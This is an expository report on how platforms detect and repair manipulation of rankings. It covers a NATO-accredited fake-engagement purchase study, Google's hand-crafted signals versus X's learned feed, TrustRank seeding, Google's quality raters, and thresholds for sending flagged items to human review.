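Human judgement loses this advantage when it becomes predictable. A reviewer who approves every account with a photograph and ten earlier reviews applies a fixed rule, which brokers can discover by submitting accounts and noting which ones are approved. An operator can still announce how often it checks, as Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume, because a known 20% chance of being checked deters people who can't tell whether their own case will be checked. If the operator announced which cases it would check, cheats would know how to avoid the checks.

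### NATO's purchase of fake engagement

*Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports an experiment on seven live platforms by a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga. Between September and November 2025, the researchers published 126 non-political posts from 28 fake accounts. They then bought likes, comments, shares, views and followers from ten sellers, and identified 30,011 fake accounts that delivered the orders. The total price was small, but the exact figure is unclear because the study gives €252 as the cost of both the ordinary purchases and a separate test on advertisements.

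The prices in the table come from PPC Land and are for 100 likes, 100 comments, 1,000 views and 100 followers.

| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement still online after four weeks | Same measure in 2024 | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% | 99% | €3.52 |
| X | 82% | 43% | 62% | €12.08 |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% | 79% | €12.05 |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% | Not tested | €1.41 |
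| Facebook | 39% | 79% | 93% | €2.73 |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% | 99% | €1.73 |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% | Almost 100% | €2.36 |

The study contains two different figures for TikTok's remaining engagement. Across platforms, weighted equally, the average removal rate for accounts rose from 13% in 2024 to 50.4%. Every platform tested in both years also removed more of the fake engagement than before, so defenses improved in some respects.

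Removing an account doesn't necessarily undo what it did. VKontakte, a Russian social network, deleted nearly all the fake accounts but left 70% of their activity in place. Bluesky deleted over half of its fake accounts but none of their activity. A ranking system that counts likes could keep ranking a post higher after the accounts that liked it are deleted.

Bought engagement cost the most on X and YouTube, the two platforms where the least of it survived. This is consistent with better defences raising sellers' costs, but seven platforms are too few to rule out other explanations, such as higher demand.

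Sellers delivered about 76.5% of the orders within 72 hours, compared with about 96% in 2024. That is probably still quick enough to matter, because posts tend to attract most of their viewers early. Likes that disappear in the fourth week may already have helped a post reach those viewers.

The researchers also asked Cyabra, a firm that analyses fake accounts, to compare those from 2018–2023 with those from 2024–2025. The older accounts mostly interacted with one another and formed dense clusters. The newer ones more often replied to journalists and influencers, with AI-written comments that fitted the conversation. A detector that relied on the clusters would have lost its main signal. The comparison used Cyabra's own models and datasets, so it is weaker evidence than the purchases.

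The experiment tested each platform's whole defence, people and software together, so it can't show what either would have achieved alone. TikTok told the researchers that it uses dedicated teams as well as machine-learning models. The experiment also counted visible engagement without measuring its effect on ranking. A platform might leave fake likes visible but ignore them when ranking.

Reports from users achieved little. Five weeks after the purchases, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues reported a sample of the fake accounts, and five days later no platform had removed more than a quarter of them. When they contacted TikTok directly and shared some of the manipulated posts, TikTok removed the fake activity from those posts but left it on the ones they hadn't shared.

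## Hand-written signals and end-to-end learning

When an investigator learns how a broker works, ranking engineers still have to turn the discovery into something the software can measure. Systems differ in how much of this work engineers do by hand. Some engineers design hand-crafted signals, whose form and thresholds they can inspect and change, even if software fits some of the numbers to data. Others use end-to-end learning, training one model to go from raw inputs to scores without any signals designed by engineers. Google has described its search engine as close to the hand-crafted design, and X describes its feed as close to the end-to-end one.

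### Google's choice in 2008

In May 2008 Anand Rajaraman, who taught computer science at Stanford, wrote about a conversation with Peter Norvig, Google's director of research. The blog post *Machines versus humans at Google* (glinden, 2008) quotes a long passage from his account. Google ranked pages with a formula that combined about 200 signals. Rajaraman thought this was an ideal job for machine learning because Google had plenty of usage data and many quality raters, people paid to grade search results.

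Google had built a learned model whose best version was as good as the hand-tuned formula, and sometimes better, on Google's own quality measures. According to KDnuggets' *Can a Machine Learning Algorithm ever be fully trusted?* (2008), Google ran the model in parallel with the formula but still showed the public the formula's results.

Norvig suggested that this was partly hubris, since the experts who had written the formula believed they could beat a learned model. The search team also worried that a learned model was more likely than the formula to make catastrophic errors on searches unlike the model's training data.

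Similar average scores don't rule out such errors. Suppose engineers test both rankers on 10,000 searches, and the learned one does 0.01 points better on 9,990 of them but a full point worse on the other ten. Its average is still higher. Clicks might not expose the problem either. SEO Book's *Google Does Not Directly Use Search Usage Data in Relevancy Algorithms* quotes a follow-up post by Rajaraman, who reported that usage data never changed much when Google tried new ranking models. People clicked the top result because they trusted Google, and they didn't know about the better results they weren't seeing.

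Norvig didn't mention manipulation, but the worry about unfamiliar searches applies to it, because spammers deliberately create pages unlike those a model has seen. Still, this is a second-hand account of a team's beliefs, with no example of a catastrophic error.

### What "hand-crafted" means at Google

The two court exhibits from 2025 show that Google still held a similar view 17 years later. According to the US Department of Justice's notes of the February call, Hyung-Jin Kim said that almost every signal was hand-crafted, apart from RankBrain and DeepRank, which use language models.

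In extreme cases, a Google engineer looked at the data and picked the midpoint of a signal's curve by hand. For most signals, Google ran a regression, a statistical method that finds the numbers that best fit the data. The data included page content, users' clicks and raters' grades. Hand-crafted signals are therefore fitted to data too, and someone who poisons the clicks can distort them. But an engineer knows what each signal measures and can change its curve.

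Kim mentioned one kind of curve by name, the S-shaped sigmoid:

s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here x is the raw measurement, m is the value of x at which the signal reaches 0.5, and k sets how steeply the signal rises. Suppose x is the number of sites that link to a page, k is 0.1 and m is 50. Engineers then discover that link sellers usually supply about 80 links, so they consider raising m to 120.

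| Sites linking to the page | Signal with midpoint 50 | Signal with midpoint 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 80 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change would remove nearly all the benefit of 80 bought links. It would also hurt an honest site with 100 links almost as badly, and the engineers can see this before they release it. They would probably do better to find a way to discount the sellers' links.

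Google's way of combining signals also helps engineers trace a problem. According to the US Department of Justice notes of the January call, Pandu Nayak said that each top-level signal is a weighted sum of the logarithms of raw signals. With logarithms, going from 100 links to 1,000 adds only as much as going from 10 to 100, so each further gain of that size costs a link buyer ten times as much. Google also designs signals to be monotonic, meaning that increasing a signal always moves a page in the same direction. This makes repairs more predictable, but it also helps attackers, who know that increasing a helpful signal won't lower a page's ranking.

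Nayak demonstrated an internal debugging tool by searching for "james allan umass". The tool showed how Google had expanded the query, for example by turning "umass" into "University of Massachusetts". It listed the ten results with each page's total score and its score on every top-level signal. Engineers can compare any two results, so if a spam page outranks a good one, they can start with the signal where the two differ most.

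Kim said Google hand-crafts signals so that if anything breaks, it "knows what to fix". Kim said that Microsoft, by contrast, builds very complex systems with machine learning, which makes it hard to know where to start a repair, and that deep learning has made this worse. Google had expressed a similar reluctance to use learned systems it couldn't debug in 2017, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Not All Google Search Algorithms Are Suitable For Machine Learning*.

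The exhibits give a few examples of repairs. Engineers developed new signals in response to content farms. They also changed the ranking after reports that a Holocaust denier's page came first for the query "did the Holocaust occur", although the notes don't identify which signals the engineers changed. Google retires signals that become less useful as the web changes.

Engineers also choose the system's objective. At Google, this is not simply to predict clicks, because clicks are easy to fake. Clicks still affect the ranking through Navboost and the regressions, but when they enter as separate signals, an engineer can correct or limit their effect. If the whole system learned to predict clicks, fake clicks would distort its objective.

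Both engineers had reason to stress the human work behind Google's signals, because Google was resisting proposals to make it share data with competitors. Kim argued that competitors could use the data to copy Google's curves. Kim also counted signals without saying how much each one matters. Almost every signal would still be hand-crafted even if two learned signals out of a hundred determined half the score.

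Curves that are easy to inspect are also easy to imitate or evade once outsiders know them. Kim said that a leak of Google documents had named parts of the ranking system but not the specific curves and thresholds. Google's approach therefore depends on keeping the details visible to engineers but secret from spammers.

### Learned signals inside Google

Google uses learned models but tries to keep them understandable. It found that it could break DeepRank's output into parts that resembled traditional signals, and that combining those parts with traditional signals improved results. Kim described a related system, eDeepRank, as an attempt to make signals based on language models more transparent.

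Nayak, quoted in Search Engine Land, says that a set of signals first cuts tens of thousands of pages to several hundred, which the next phase ranks using machine learning among other things. A learned model in that phase can't promote a page that the earlier signals excluded.

RankEmbed, one of Google's main learned signals, gives some support to the 2008 worry. Nayak said it was extremely fast and worked well on common queries but could perform poorly on rare ones. Rare queries are attractive to spammers because they often have few competing pages.

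Nayak also said in January 2025 that Google was rethinking search from the ground up and giving language models a larger role. He said the time they take to run was one consideration. Models now write answers from the pages that Google's ranking systems retrieve. The exhibits describe those ranking systems as they were in early 2025, so hand-crafted signals may matter less now.

### X's learned feed

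Social Media Today quotes Elon Musk, the owner of X, as saying that X's feed had been "purely AI" driven since November 2025. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported that when X released the code in January 2026, it wrote in the documentation that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature".

In an older design, an engineer might choose to measure how often a user liked an author's posts last month. X instead gives its model the user's history of likes, replies, shares and other actions, and the model learns what matters. According to X's May 2026 notes, one network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, and another turns each post into a list. To find posts by strangers, the software looks for posts whose lists match the user's.

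A second model then ranks these posts together with posts from followed accounts. It is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, and X adapted it from its Grok-1 model. It uses the user's history and the post itself to predict the chance of 15 actions, from liking the post to reporting it. The model can't compare candidate posts with one another, so a post's predicted probabilities don't depend on the other candidates. X says this makes scores consistent and lets the software store them for reuse.

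X says the design makes its data systems much simpler, because engineers no longer have to build and maintain separate features for relevance. Google Cloud similarly says learned search lets a relatively small team avoid tweaking ranking formulas. It adds that learned representations of words can outperform hand-written lists of synonyms, especially on rare queries. This is consistent with what Nayak said, because RankEmbed could be better than a list of synonyms and still worse than the rest of Google's ranking system.

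A learned model can also find patterns that no engineer has thought of. Suppose people often reply to a certain style of post and then mute its author. The model could learn to predict the muting from the post and the reader's history, even though nobody had written a signal for that style. It would need enough examples, and it would learn from fake replies as readily as from real ones.

### The rules that X kept and added

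X's claim covers only features that measure relevance. Engineers still set the weights, hand-written rules still filter posts and adjust the scores of prolific authors and accounts the user doesn't follow, and separate classifiers look for spam. The system is therefore end-to-end only from the user's history to the predicted actions.

X has also added rules since the January release. From 23 February, developers could use X's programming interface to reply to a post only if its author had mentioned their account or quoted their post, according to PiunikaWeb's *X API blocks automated spam replies* (2026). Automated accounts had been filling popular conversations with instant replies. This fixed rule needs no prediction, and a bot can't get around it by writing better replies.

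The problem continued, and Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* describes a later campaign in which X removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to reply automatically. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said most of the accounts were posting about AI to build an audience and attract paid promotion from AI companies. X wrongly labelled one user's account as spam and restored it about 12 hours after the user requested a review.

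Bier also described a spammer who had changed tactics 40 times in six months, each time after X blocked the previous method. Bier said X now took 12 to 18 hours to respond, whereas such spam would have lasted for months at Twitter. If X had blocked all 40 methods that quickly, they would have worked for a total of only 20 to 30 days. But the spammer kept returning, so the business was probably still worthwhile.

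Hutchinson (2026), in *X updates its engagement bait detection*, reported in July that X was also using Grok to find accounts that solicit engagement and remove them from its revenue-sharing program for creators.

According to Mick's AI-assisted reading of the code, X had brought similar judgements into the ranking itself by early December. Grok labels posts that seem to push people to reply, share or click. If a post has the reply label, X's written rule leaves predicted replies out of its score. Mick couldn't confirm that the rule was active, because one switch wasn't in the public code.

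Other labels mute individual replies for 30 days, such as a reply sent within seconds of a stranger's post. In late November X exempted people answering a post that had mentioned them, and about a week later, people answering a reply to their own post. The public code also contains a hand-crafted rule, switched off, that would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if the post had more than seven reposts per 100 likes.

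X may also have retrained its ranking model to resist spam, but most of the measures it has described publicly work outside the model. Its approach is therefore closer to Google's than the two companies' descriptions suggest, because X puts inspectable rules around a learned model and Google converts parts of its learned models into signals that engineers can inspect.

X's public code only partly shows how the live feed works. The August release made the code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch article quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. But *What's missing*, an unsigned guide, lists several omissions, including the live model's trained numbers, the spam-checking system's instructions and several cut-offs, which X replaced with 9.99. Hiding the cut-offs makes sense if spammers also read the code. In July Musk promised to invite outside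 reviewers to check that the live system matches the code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

### Repairing each design after an attack

Suppose a broker controls 900 accounts that reply to clients' posts. One client's post has 1,000 repliers, of whom 100 are genuine, and it outranks a better post that also has 100 genuine repliers.

In a hand-crafted system, one signal might be the base-10 logarithm of the number of repliers. A user complains, and an engineer opens the debugging tool to compare the two posts. The client's post scores 3 on this signal and the better post scores 2, while their other scores are similar. The engineer finds that 900 of the accounts replying to the client's post reply only to the same 40 clients. The engineer changes the signal to ignore accounts like these, and both posts now score 2.

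Before releasing the change, the engineer runs it on old posts and finds that it also ignores the members of a small choir, who reply only to each other. The engineer adds an exception and releases it. The broker will eventually notice and tell the accounts to reply to strangers too, so the engineer will have to look again.

In an end-to-end system like X's, the engineer can still see which prediction is too high. Suppose the model predicts a 6% chance that a reader will reply to the client's post and a 1% chance that a reader will reply to the better one. With X's August weight of 5 for a reply, these predictions add 0.30 to the first post's score and 0.05 to the second's. But the engineer can't look up the reason for the 6%, because it depends on a huge number of learned values. The model may be responding to the author, the wording or the histories of particular readers. The engineer can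 change one input at a time and score the post again, which may narrow down the cause but doesn't prove it.

Lowering the weight for replies would be quick but crude. Cutting it from 5 to 1 reduces the client's gain to 0.06, but it also reduces the better post's gain to 0.01 and lowers the gain from every other real conversation on the site. X's labelling rule is more precise because, if the label is correct, it would reduce the client's gain from 0.30 to zero without changing the better post's.

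A more thorough repair is to delete the 900 accounts' replies from the log and retrain the model. The new model may score unrelated posts differently, so engineers have to test it much more widely than a change to one signal. But a spam classifier trained on the 900 accounts as labelled examples may recognise other groups of fake accounts that nobody has described, whereas the hand-written fix catches only accounts that match its rule.

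Hand-crafted signals therefore help most with diagnosis. In both designs, someone first has to notice the problem and discover that the 900 accounts belong together. The advantage also shrinks as a system grows, because a hundred interacting signals can be hard to understand even if each one is simple.

A strange ranking can come from a software fault as well as an attack. In July 2026, MediaPost's *X* (2026) reported that X had fixed a coding fault that may have filled feeds with posts from outside the accounts people followed. Successful manipulation could look much the same to a user. Engineers who can trace a score to its source can tell a fault from an attack sooner, whether the system uses hand-written signals or end-to-end learning.

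Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of how well the two designs recover from attacks. Comparing Google with X won't show which design recovers better, because web search and a social feed attract different attackers, and the companies differ in staff, data and access to accounts. The NATO-accredited centre's experiment with buying fake engagement is also weak evidence. X did relatively well, but the centre made its purchases from September to November 2025, mostly before the date Musk gave for the switch to a feed driven purely by AI.

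A fair test would give two teams the same items, the same attackers and the same number of engineers. It would measure how long each attack stayed profitable and how many legitimate items each repair harmed. Google had a learned ranker and a hand-built one running side by side in 2008, but Rajaraman reported only how good their results were.

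## Expert labels and quality raters

Comparing two rankers requires deciding which results are good. Clicks are too biased and too easy to buy to be a reliable guide, so operators pay people to judge a small number of items. Operators then treat these judgments, called reference labels, as correct when they train or test a ranker.

Labeling the whole web by hand would be too expensive, so the value of a label depends on how much software can infer from it about unchecked items. TrustRank, a 2004 method, used 178 approved websites to help rank 31 million.

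### How TrustRank spreads approval

TrustRank assumes that good pages seldom link to bad ones, because people who make good pages have little reason to recommend spam. Gyöngyi and colleagues call this assumption "approximate isolation". It doesn't hold in reverse, since spammers often link to good pages, and it is only approximate because spammers can trick honest people into linking to their pages. One trick is the honey pot, a set of pages that attracts links with useful content, such as copies of Unix documentation, and passes the benefit to spam through hidden links.

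The software first chooses pages for an expert to check. Approval spreads further from a page that leads to many others, so the software runs PageRank with every link reversed. This gives high scores to pages that link to many pages, which in turn link to many more. The expert examines the highest-scoring pages, and those that pass become the seeds.

The software then runs a modified PageRank forwards. Ordinary PageRank models a reader who follows a random link 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random page. In TrustRank, the reader jumps only to seeds, so a page scores well if it is within a few links of a seed. As in PageRank, each page passes on 85% of its score, divided equally among its links, so trust weakens with distance. Dividing the score makes sense here because someone who links to five pages has probably chosen them more carefully than someone who links to 500.

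A link farm gains nothing from its size under this method, because its pages have no trust to pass on until a page with some trust links to one of them.

### The seven-page web

Gyöngyi and colleagues illustrate the method with a web of four good pages and three bad ones. Reversed PageRank ranks pages 2, 4 and 5 highest. The expert approves pages 2 and 4 and rejects page 5.

| Page | Good or bad | Pages linking to it | Expert's verdict | Trust score |
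|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | None | Not examined | 0 |
| 2 | Good | 1 and 3 | Approved | 0.18 |
| 3 | Good | 2 and 6 | Not examined | 0.12 |
| 4 | Good | 2 | Approved | 0.15 |
| 5 | Bad | 4 | Rejected | 0.13 |
| 6 | Bad | 5 | Not examined | 0.05 |
| 7 | Bad | 5 | Not examined | 0.05 |

The two seeds share the 15% that PageRank would have spread over all seven pages, so each starts with 0.075. Page 4, one of the seeds, also receives about 0.077 from page 2, which splits 85% of its 0.18 score between two links. That brings page 4 to about 0.15. Its only link leads to page 5, which receives 85% of that, or about 0.13.

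Page 5 therefore outranks page 3, a good page, even though the expert examined page 5 and rejected it. In TrustRank, a rejection only stops a page from becoming a seed, and trust can still reach it through links. An operator could fix this by removing every page the expert rejects, but that wouldn't help with a bad page the expert never saw. Page 1 is good, but it scores lower than all the spam because no page links to it and the expert didn't examine it.

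### The AltaVista experiment

The researchers tested TrustRank on the pages the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003, grouped into 31,003,946 sites. At first, many of the candidates that reversed PageRank scored highest were spam, because spammers had copied the whole Open Directory, a large public catalogue of links. The researchers took the top 25,000 sites and kept only those listed in at least one major web directory, which left about 7,900.

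They examined the first 1,250 of these by hand and kept 178. A site had to be free of spam and run by an identifiable authority, such as a government body, a university or a company. They added the second condition because sites run by such an authority were less likely to deteriorate.

To measure the result, they sorted all the sites by PageRank into 20 groups, each with 5% of the total PageRank. The top group had only 86 sites and the bottom one had 5 million. They checked 50 random sites from each group and could use 748 of the 1,000, of which 135 were spam. They then sorted the sites by TrustRank into groups of the same sizes. The top five TrustRank groups contained virtually no spam, while spam made up almost 20% of the second PageRank group and reached 50% in the ninth and tenth. Spam sites from the second PageRank group fell by an average of seven groups under TrustRank.

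TrustRank was much less useful for deciding which sites to leave out altogether. If AltaVista had kept only the top ten TrustRank groups, 86% of the remaining sample sites would have been good, compared with 82% of the whole sample, and AltaVista would have lost 45% of the good ones.

The paper's first author, who had learned to recognise spam by watching search-engine experts at work, assigned all the labels. The checking took weeks because judging one site meant reading many of its pages and the sites it linked to. The same person chose the seeds and graded the sample, so any type of spam they couldn't recognise would have gone unnoticed in both. The percentages for individual groups are rough because each comes from a few dozen sites, but the difference at the top of the ranking is too large to be explained by small samples alone.

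### What the seeds miss

More than 13 million of the sites had no incoming links, so TrustRank gave them all a score of zero and couldn't separate the good ones from the bad. The researchers point out that PageRank already puts such sites at the bottom, where few people see them. This low ranking limits the harm to searchers but doesn't help the owner of a good new site.

The author also couldn't judge 43 of the sample sites, mostly East Asian ones, because they had no English translation. Experts can't approve seed sites in languages they can't read, so sites in those languages have to depend on links from elsewhere.

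Seeds can also cover topics unevenly. In *Topical TrustRank*, Wu, Goel and Davison showed that TrustRank favours topics with many seeds. In their eight-page example, one topic has one seed and another has two. A page one link away from the single seed scores 0.060, while a page two links away from any seed scores 0.085 because it receives trust from both topics. If the second page were spam, it would outrank a page that is probably safer. Wu and colleagues calculated trust separately for each topic and added the results, which gave the first page 0.173 and the second 0.152. On real data, their best version left up to 43.1% less spam among the top-ranked sites than TrustRank did.

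Covering more topics takes more seed sites. Gyöngyi and colleagues used 178 that they had checked themselves. For a test on Swiss websites, Wu and colleagues took about 20,000 from a topic directory, but they acknowledge that a directory's editors may not be experts at spotting spam and may let some in. An operator with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between a few reliable labels and many less reliable ones.

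### What quality raters do

Google's quality raters mostly judge whether a result is trustworthy and useful to the person searching, whereas TrustRank's expert had to decide whether a site was trying to deceive search engines. According to Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023), a short overview of the work, there are about 16,000 raters, who together speak more than 80 languages. Outside companies employ them, and they have to pass a test on the full manual, Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), which is public and 182 pages long. The manual's September 2025 edition was still current in early October 2026, according to Rijo's *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2026).

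Raters give two kinds of grade. Page Quality runs from Lowest to Highest and measures how well a page achieves its purpose. A page with any deception gets Lowest. Needs Met runs from Fails to Meet to Fully Meets and depends on the search. If someone in California searches for "batman", a page about the Turkish city of Batman gets Fails to Meet, however good the page is. Google tells raters to judge on behalf of people in their own region and to set aside their personal opinions.

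Suppose a rater receives a page of casino reviews whose web address looks like a primary school's. Google suggests looking up the address in the Internet Archive, a library of old web pages, to see whether a school once owned it. If one did, and the new page offers visitors little or nothing, the rater should rate the page Lowest. Google also lets raters give that rating on a strong suspicion of deception, without proof. This is reasonable because the rating, unlike a penalty, has no direct consequences for the site's owner.

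### How grades test a ranking change

When engineers propose a change, Google samples perhaps a few hundred searches. In a side-by-side experiment, raters see the results with and without the change, say which they prefer and explain why. Google (2008) described much the same method. The company ran 124,942 of these experiments in 2023, along with 719,326 search quality tests, and launched 4,781 changes, according to Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing*.

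Suppose engineers want to discount links from a suspected link seller, and raters compare the old and new results for 300 searches. They see no difference in 200, prefer the new results in 60 and prefer the old ones in 40. If the change made no difference to quality, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time, so the engineers might want a larger sample. They should also read why raters preferred the old results in those 40 searches, which could reveal that the new rule has pushed down an honest site.

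Google also combines grades into a single "information satisfaction" score from 0 to 100. Rijo reports that Pandu Nayak, then Google's vice president of search, told a court in 2023 that losing Wikipedia would lower the score by about half a point. A spam campaign on a few thousand obscure searches would hardly change the score.

A new tactic might not appear in an ordinary sample either. If it affects one search in 10,000, a random sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including an affected search. Google can build a sample around a particular kind of search, but only after somebody suspects a problem there. Raters are therefore better at showing whether a repair worked than at finding that one is needed.

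### Why a grade does not demote a page

Google says that no single rating can directly move a page up or down. One reason is that its systems sort through hundreds of billions of pages. At one page a minute, 16,000 full-time raters would need about 50 years to rate 100 billion pages once, and by then most of the ratings would be out of date.

A second probable advantage, which Google doesn't mention, is that people have little reason to bribe raters. Each grade is one of hundreds in a test of the whole system, so bribing a rater would do almost nothing to harm a competitor's ranking.

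Raters' grades affect rankings indirectly. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* quotes Google as saying that ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". But Google's manual for raters says that ratings also provide examples of helpful and unhelpful results for improving search engines. Engineers fit some ranking signals to these grades. Google's two statements are compatible only if "directly" means that a grade doesn't change the position of the page it was given to. A Lowest grade for one casino page may still help the software learn to rank similar pages lower.

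### Why labels are harder to fake than clicks

A site owner can't buy grades the way they can buy clicks, because Google selects the searches and the owner, who controls only the page, has no say in who judges the results. Fooling one rater also changes only one grade, whereas each fake click adds to the promoted page's total.

Attackers may still influence which items the experts see. Spammers who copied the Open Directory got their sites to the top of the TrustRank candidate list without trying to become seeds. But they could not control how the experts judged those sites, and the researchers removed most of them with one simple filter.

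A label can also correct a signal that attackers have already distorted. If bought links have lifted a page to the top and real clicks have followed, a rater who finds the page useless can still grade it that way without knowing about the links.

### Fakes that look fine

Raters can miss manipulation of a well-written page because they can't tell who paid for the links to it or whether bots have been clicking on it. Google doesn't expect raters to recognise every spam technique in its policies, and warns them that no list of deceptive pages will ever be complete.

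Checking properly for copied text can take a lot of work. Google tells raters to search for other places where a few of the page's sentences appear. In the manual's example, a page about *The Wizard of Oz* had copied an old version of a Wikipedia article. Wikipedia's editors had since changed the wording, so a search for the copied sentences wouldn't find the current article, and the rater would have to look through archived versions.

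Few raters have time to do that for every page. Google asks them to research doubtful claims "to the extent the task time allows". India TV, citing a September 2025 *WIRED* investigation, reports that some contractors said strict time limits made them put speed before quality. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on American data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, also lists time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training among the problems. The contractors in the *WIRED* investigation worked on Google's AI products, so their complaints may not apply to everyone who rates ordinary search results.

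Using several raters helps only with mistakes that most of them don't share. If five people each judge a page correctly 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. But an invented doctor with an AI-generated portrait and plausible qualifications may fool all five for the same reason, and their agreement would then make the wrong label look more reliable.

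Some sites have no obvious right label. Gyöngyi and colleagues give the example of a group of sites whose constant links to one another could be useful cross-references or a scheme to raise their rank. The TrustRank experiment had only one labeller, so it couldn't show how often experts would disagree about such cases.

### Labels that go out of date

A correct label can become wrong when a site changes owners. If a seed's web address expires and a spammer buys it, the spammer inherits both the approval and the links. Rechecking every few months would be manageable for 178 seeds but expensive for 20,000.

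Labels also become wrong when the operator changes its rules. Rijo reports that the raters' manual didn't define expired domain abuse or the mass production of pages until January 2025, ten months after Google had banned them. The September 2025 manual still lists white-label coupons and freelance-led new sections as site reputation abuse, although Google dropped both from its own list in August 2026. Unless Google has sent raters separate instructions, they may be marking pages down for practices that Google no longer treats as violations.

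Raters are also spread unevenly across the world. Of the 16,000 raters in 2023, about 7,000 worked in North America, 4,000 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 4,000 in the Asia-Pacific region, and 1,000 in Latin America. Google doesn't need raters in proportion to population, because a few hundred searches can test a change in any language. But it can run fewer tests in languages with fewer raters, so spam in those languages probably lasts longer.

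### When AI does the rating

Quality raters now assess AI-written answers as well as web pages. Outlook Business reports that GlobalLogic, a contractor that had long supplied Google with "generalist raters" for search, added a group of "super raters" in 2023 to assess products such as AI Overviews. Many were writers or teachers, and their pay was $18 to $32 an hour. GlobalLogic laid off more than 200 contractors in 2025, and some of them feared they had trained their own replacements, according to Goreja. Workers also alleged that their ratings were helping to build tools that grade chatbot answers automatically.

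These workers' accounts don't show how much of the work Google has automated. People were still doing some of the rating in the summer of 2026, when TELUS International was running a *Content Reviewer* advertisement for part-time freelancers to rate search results for relevance and quality.

Raters can also use AI to produce labels that the operator believes are human. In September 2026, *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) relayed a report by 404 Media that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. The number of others who did the same without getting caught is unknown.

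An AI grader could check far more pages than a person, and it isn't necessarily less accurate than a tired rater with two minutes per page. But a spammer can't test 1,000 versions of a page on Google's human raters to see which one earns the best grade. If a rater secretly pastes the task into a public chatbot, the spammer can test versions on the same chatbot first.

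## Dividing cases between classifiers and reviewers

Quality raters grade results so that engineers can test the ranking system as a whole. Reviewers decide what happens to a particular review, advertisement or account, usually after a classifier has flagged it. Reviewers have time to check only a small fraction of what the public posts, so an operator has to choose which cases to give them.

### The cost of checking every flag

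Suppose a site receives 1,000,000 items, of which 0.5%, or 5,000, are manipulative. Its classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the honest items. It flags 4,750 manipulative items and 19,900 honest ones, a precision of about 19%. At two minutes an item, checking them all would take about 820 hours, or a week's work for 20 reviewers, and four-fifths of that time would go to honest items.

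Many operators use two thresholds. The software blocks any item that scores above the upper threshold, publishes any that scores below the lower one, and sends the rest to a reviewer. If 3,500 of the manipulative items and 100 honest ones score above the upper threshold, the software blocks all 3,600 without review. The table assumes reviewers make no mistakes.

| Policy | Items reviewed | Hours | Honest items blocked | Manipulative items missed |
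|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block everything flagged | 0 | 0 | 19,900 | 250 |
| Review everything flagged | 24,650 | 822 | 0 | 250 |
| Block the highest scores, review the other flagged items | 21,050 | 702 | 100 | 250 |
| The same, with a higher lower threshold (90% recall, 0.5% of honest items flagged) | 5,875 | 196 | 100 | 500 |

Automatic blocking saves only 120 hours here, because most flagged items are honest and few honest items have very high scores. Raising the lower threshold saves another 500 hours but lets 250 more manipulative items through. Reviewers would have spent about two hours per item finding those 250, compared with about 12 minutes per item for the 1,000 they still find.

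The best thresholds depend on what mistakes cost. If p is the probability that an item is manipulative, the expected costs are

publish: p × (harm from a fake)

block: (1 − p) × (harm from blocking an honest item)

review: the reviewer's time

Suppose a review costs $1, a published fake does $10 of harm, and a wrongly blocked item does $20. Reviewing is then the cheapest choice when p, the probability that an item is fake, is between 10% and 95%. On a page with ten times as many readers, a fake might do $100 of harm, which would lower the 10% threshold to 1%.

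### Google's 2011 system for advertisements

*Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild* (Sculley, Otey and colleagues, 2011) describes such a system in unusual detail, although the paper is 15 years old and concerns advertising rather than search. Google used the system to look for advertisers who sold counterfeit goods, promised impossible weight loss, hid their prices or tried to steal personal information. As in ranking, nearly all the ads were legitimate, and the dishonest advertisers kept changing tactics.

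Google used many models to score each ad, based on the ad, the page it led to and the advertiser's account. If the combined scores gave high confidence, the software allowed or blocked the ad. Otherwise, the ad might go to a human expert. Google wanted to avoid both blocking good ads and missing bad ones, so it used models with high precision for automatic blocking and models with high recall to choose cases for experts.

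For the hardest types of bad ad, Google used two stages of software. A coarse model cleared the obviously honest ads, and more specialised models then checked the rest for particular offences. This eases the base-rate problem. If 5,000 of 1,000,000 ads are bad and the coarse model clears 900,000 honest ads and no bad ones, the share of bad ads rises from 0.5% of all ads to 5% of those remaining.

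Google also trained some models on pairs of ads, one bad and one good, to score the bad one higher. This raised recall by as much as 15% at the threshold for automatic blocking. The software then converted each model's score into an estimated probability, so engineers didn't have to reset the thresholds by hand when retraining changed the meaning of the scores.

According to Search Engine Land's *Behind The Scenes In Google's Battle Against Bad Ads*, new reviewers studied examples of acceptable and unacceptable ads, practised on ads that weren't running, and then reviewed ads that few people saw before judging widely seen ones. Google also used their decisions to train its models.

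### One sample for five purposes

Google needed experts to label ads so that it could settle hard cases, train the models, spot new trends, focus expert attention on ads that many people saw, and get an unbiased measure of how well the system worked.

These aims conflict. A model learns most from the ads it classifies with low confidence, but checking only those would reveal nothing about the bad ads it approved with high confidence. A random sample of all ads would be unbiased but wasteful. In the example of a million items, the classifier missed 250 manipulative items among the roughly 975,000 it didn't flag. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged items would take 333 hours to check and would probably contain two or three manipulative ones.

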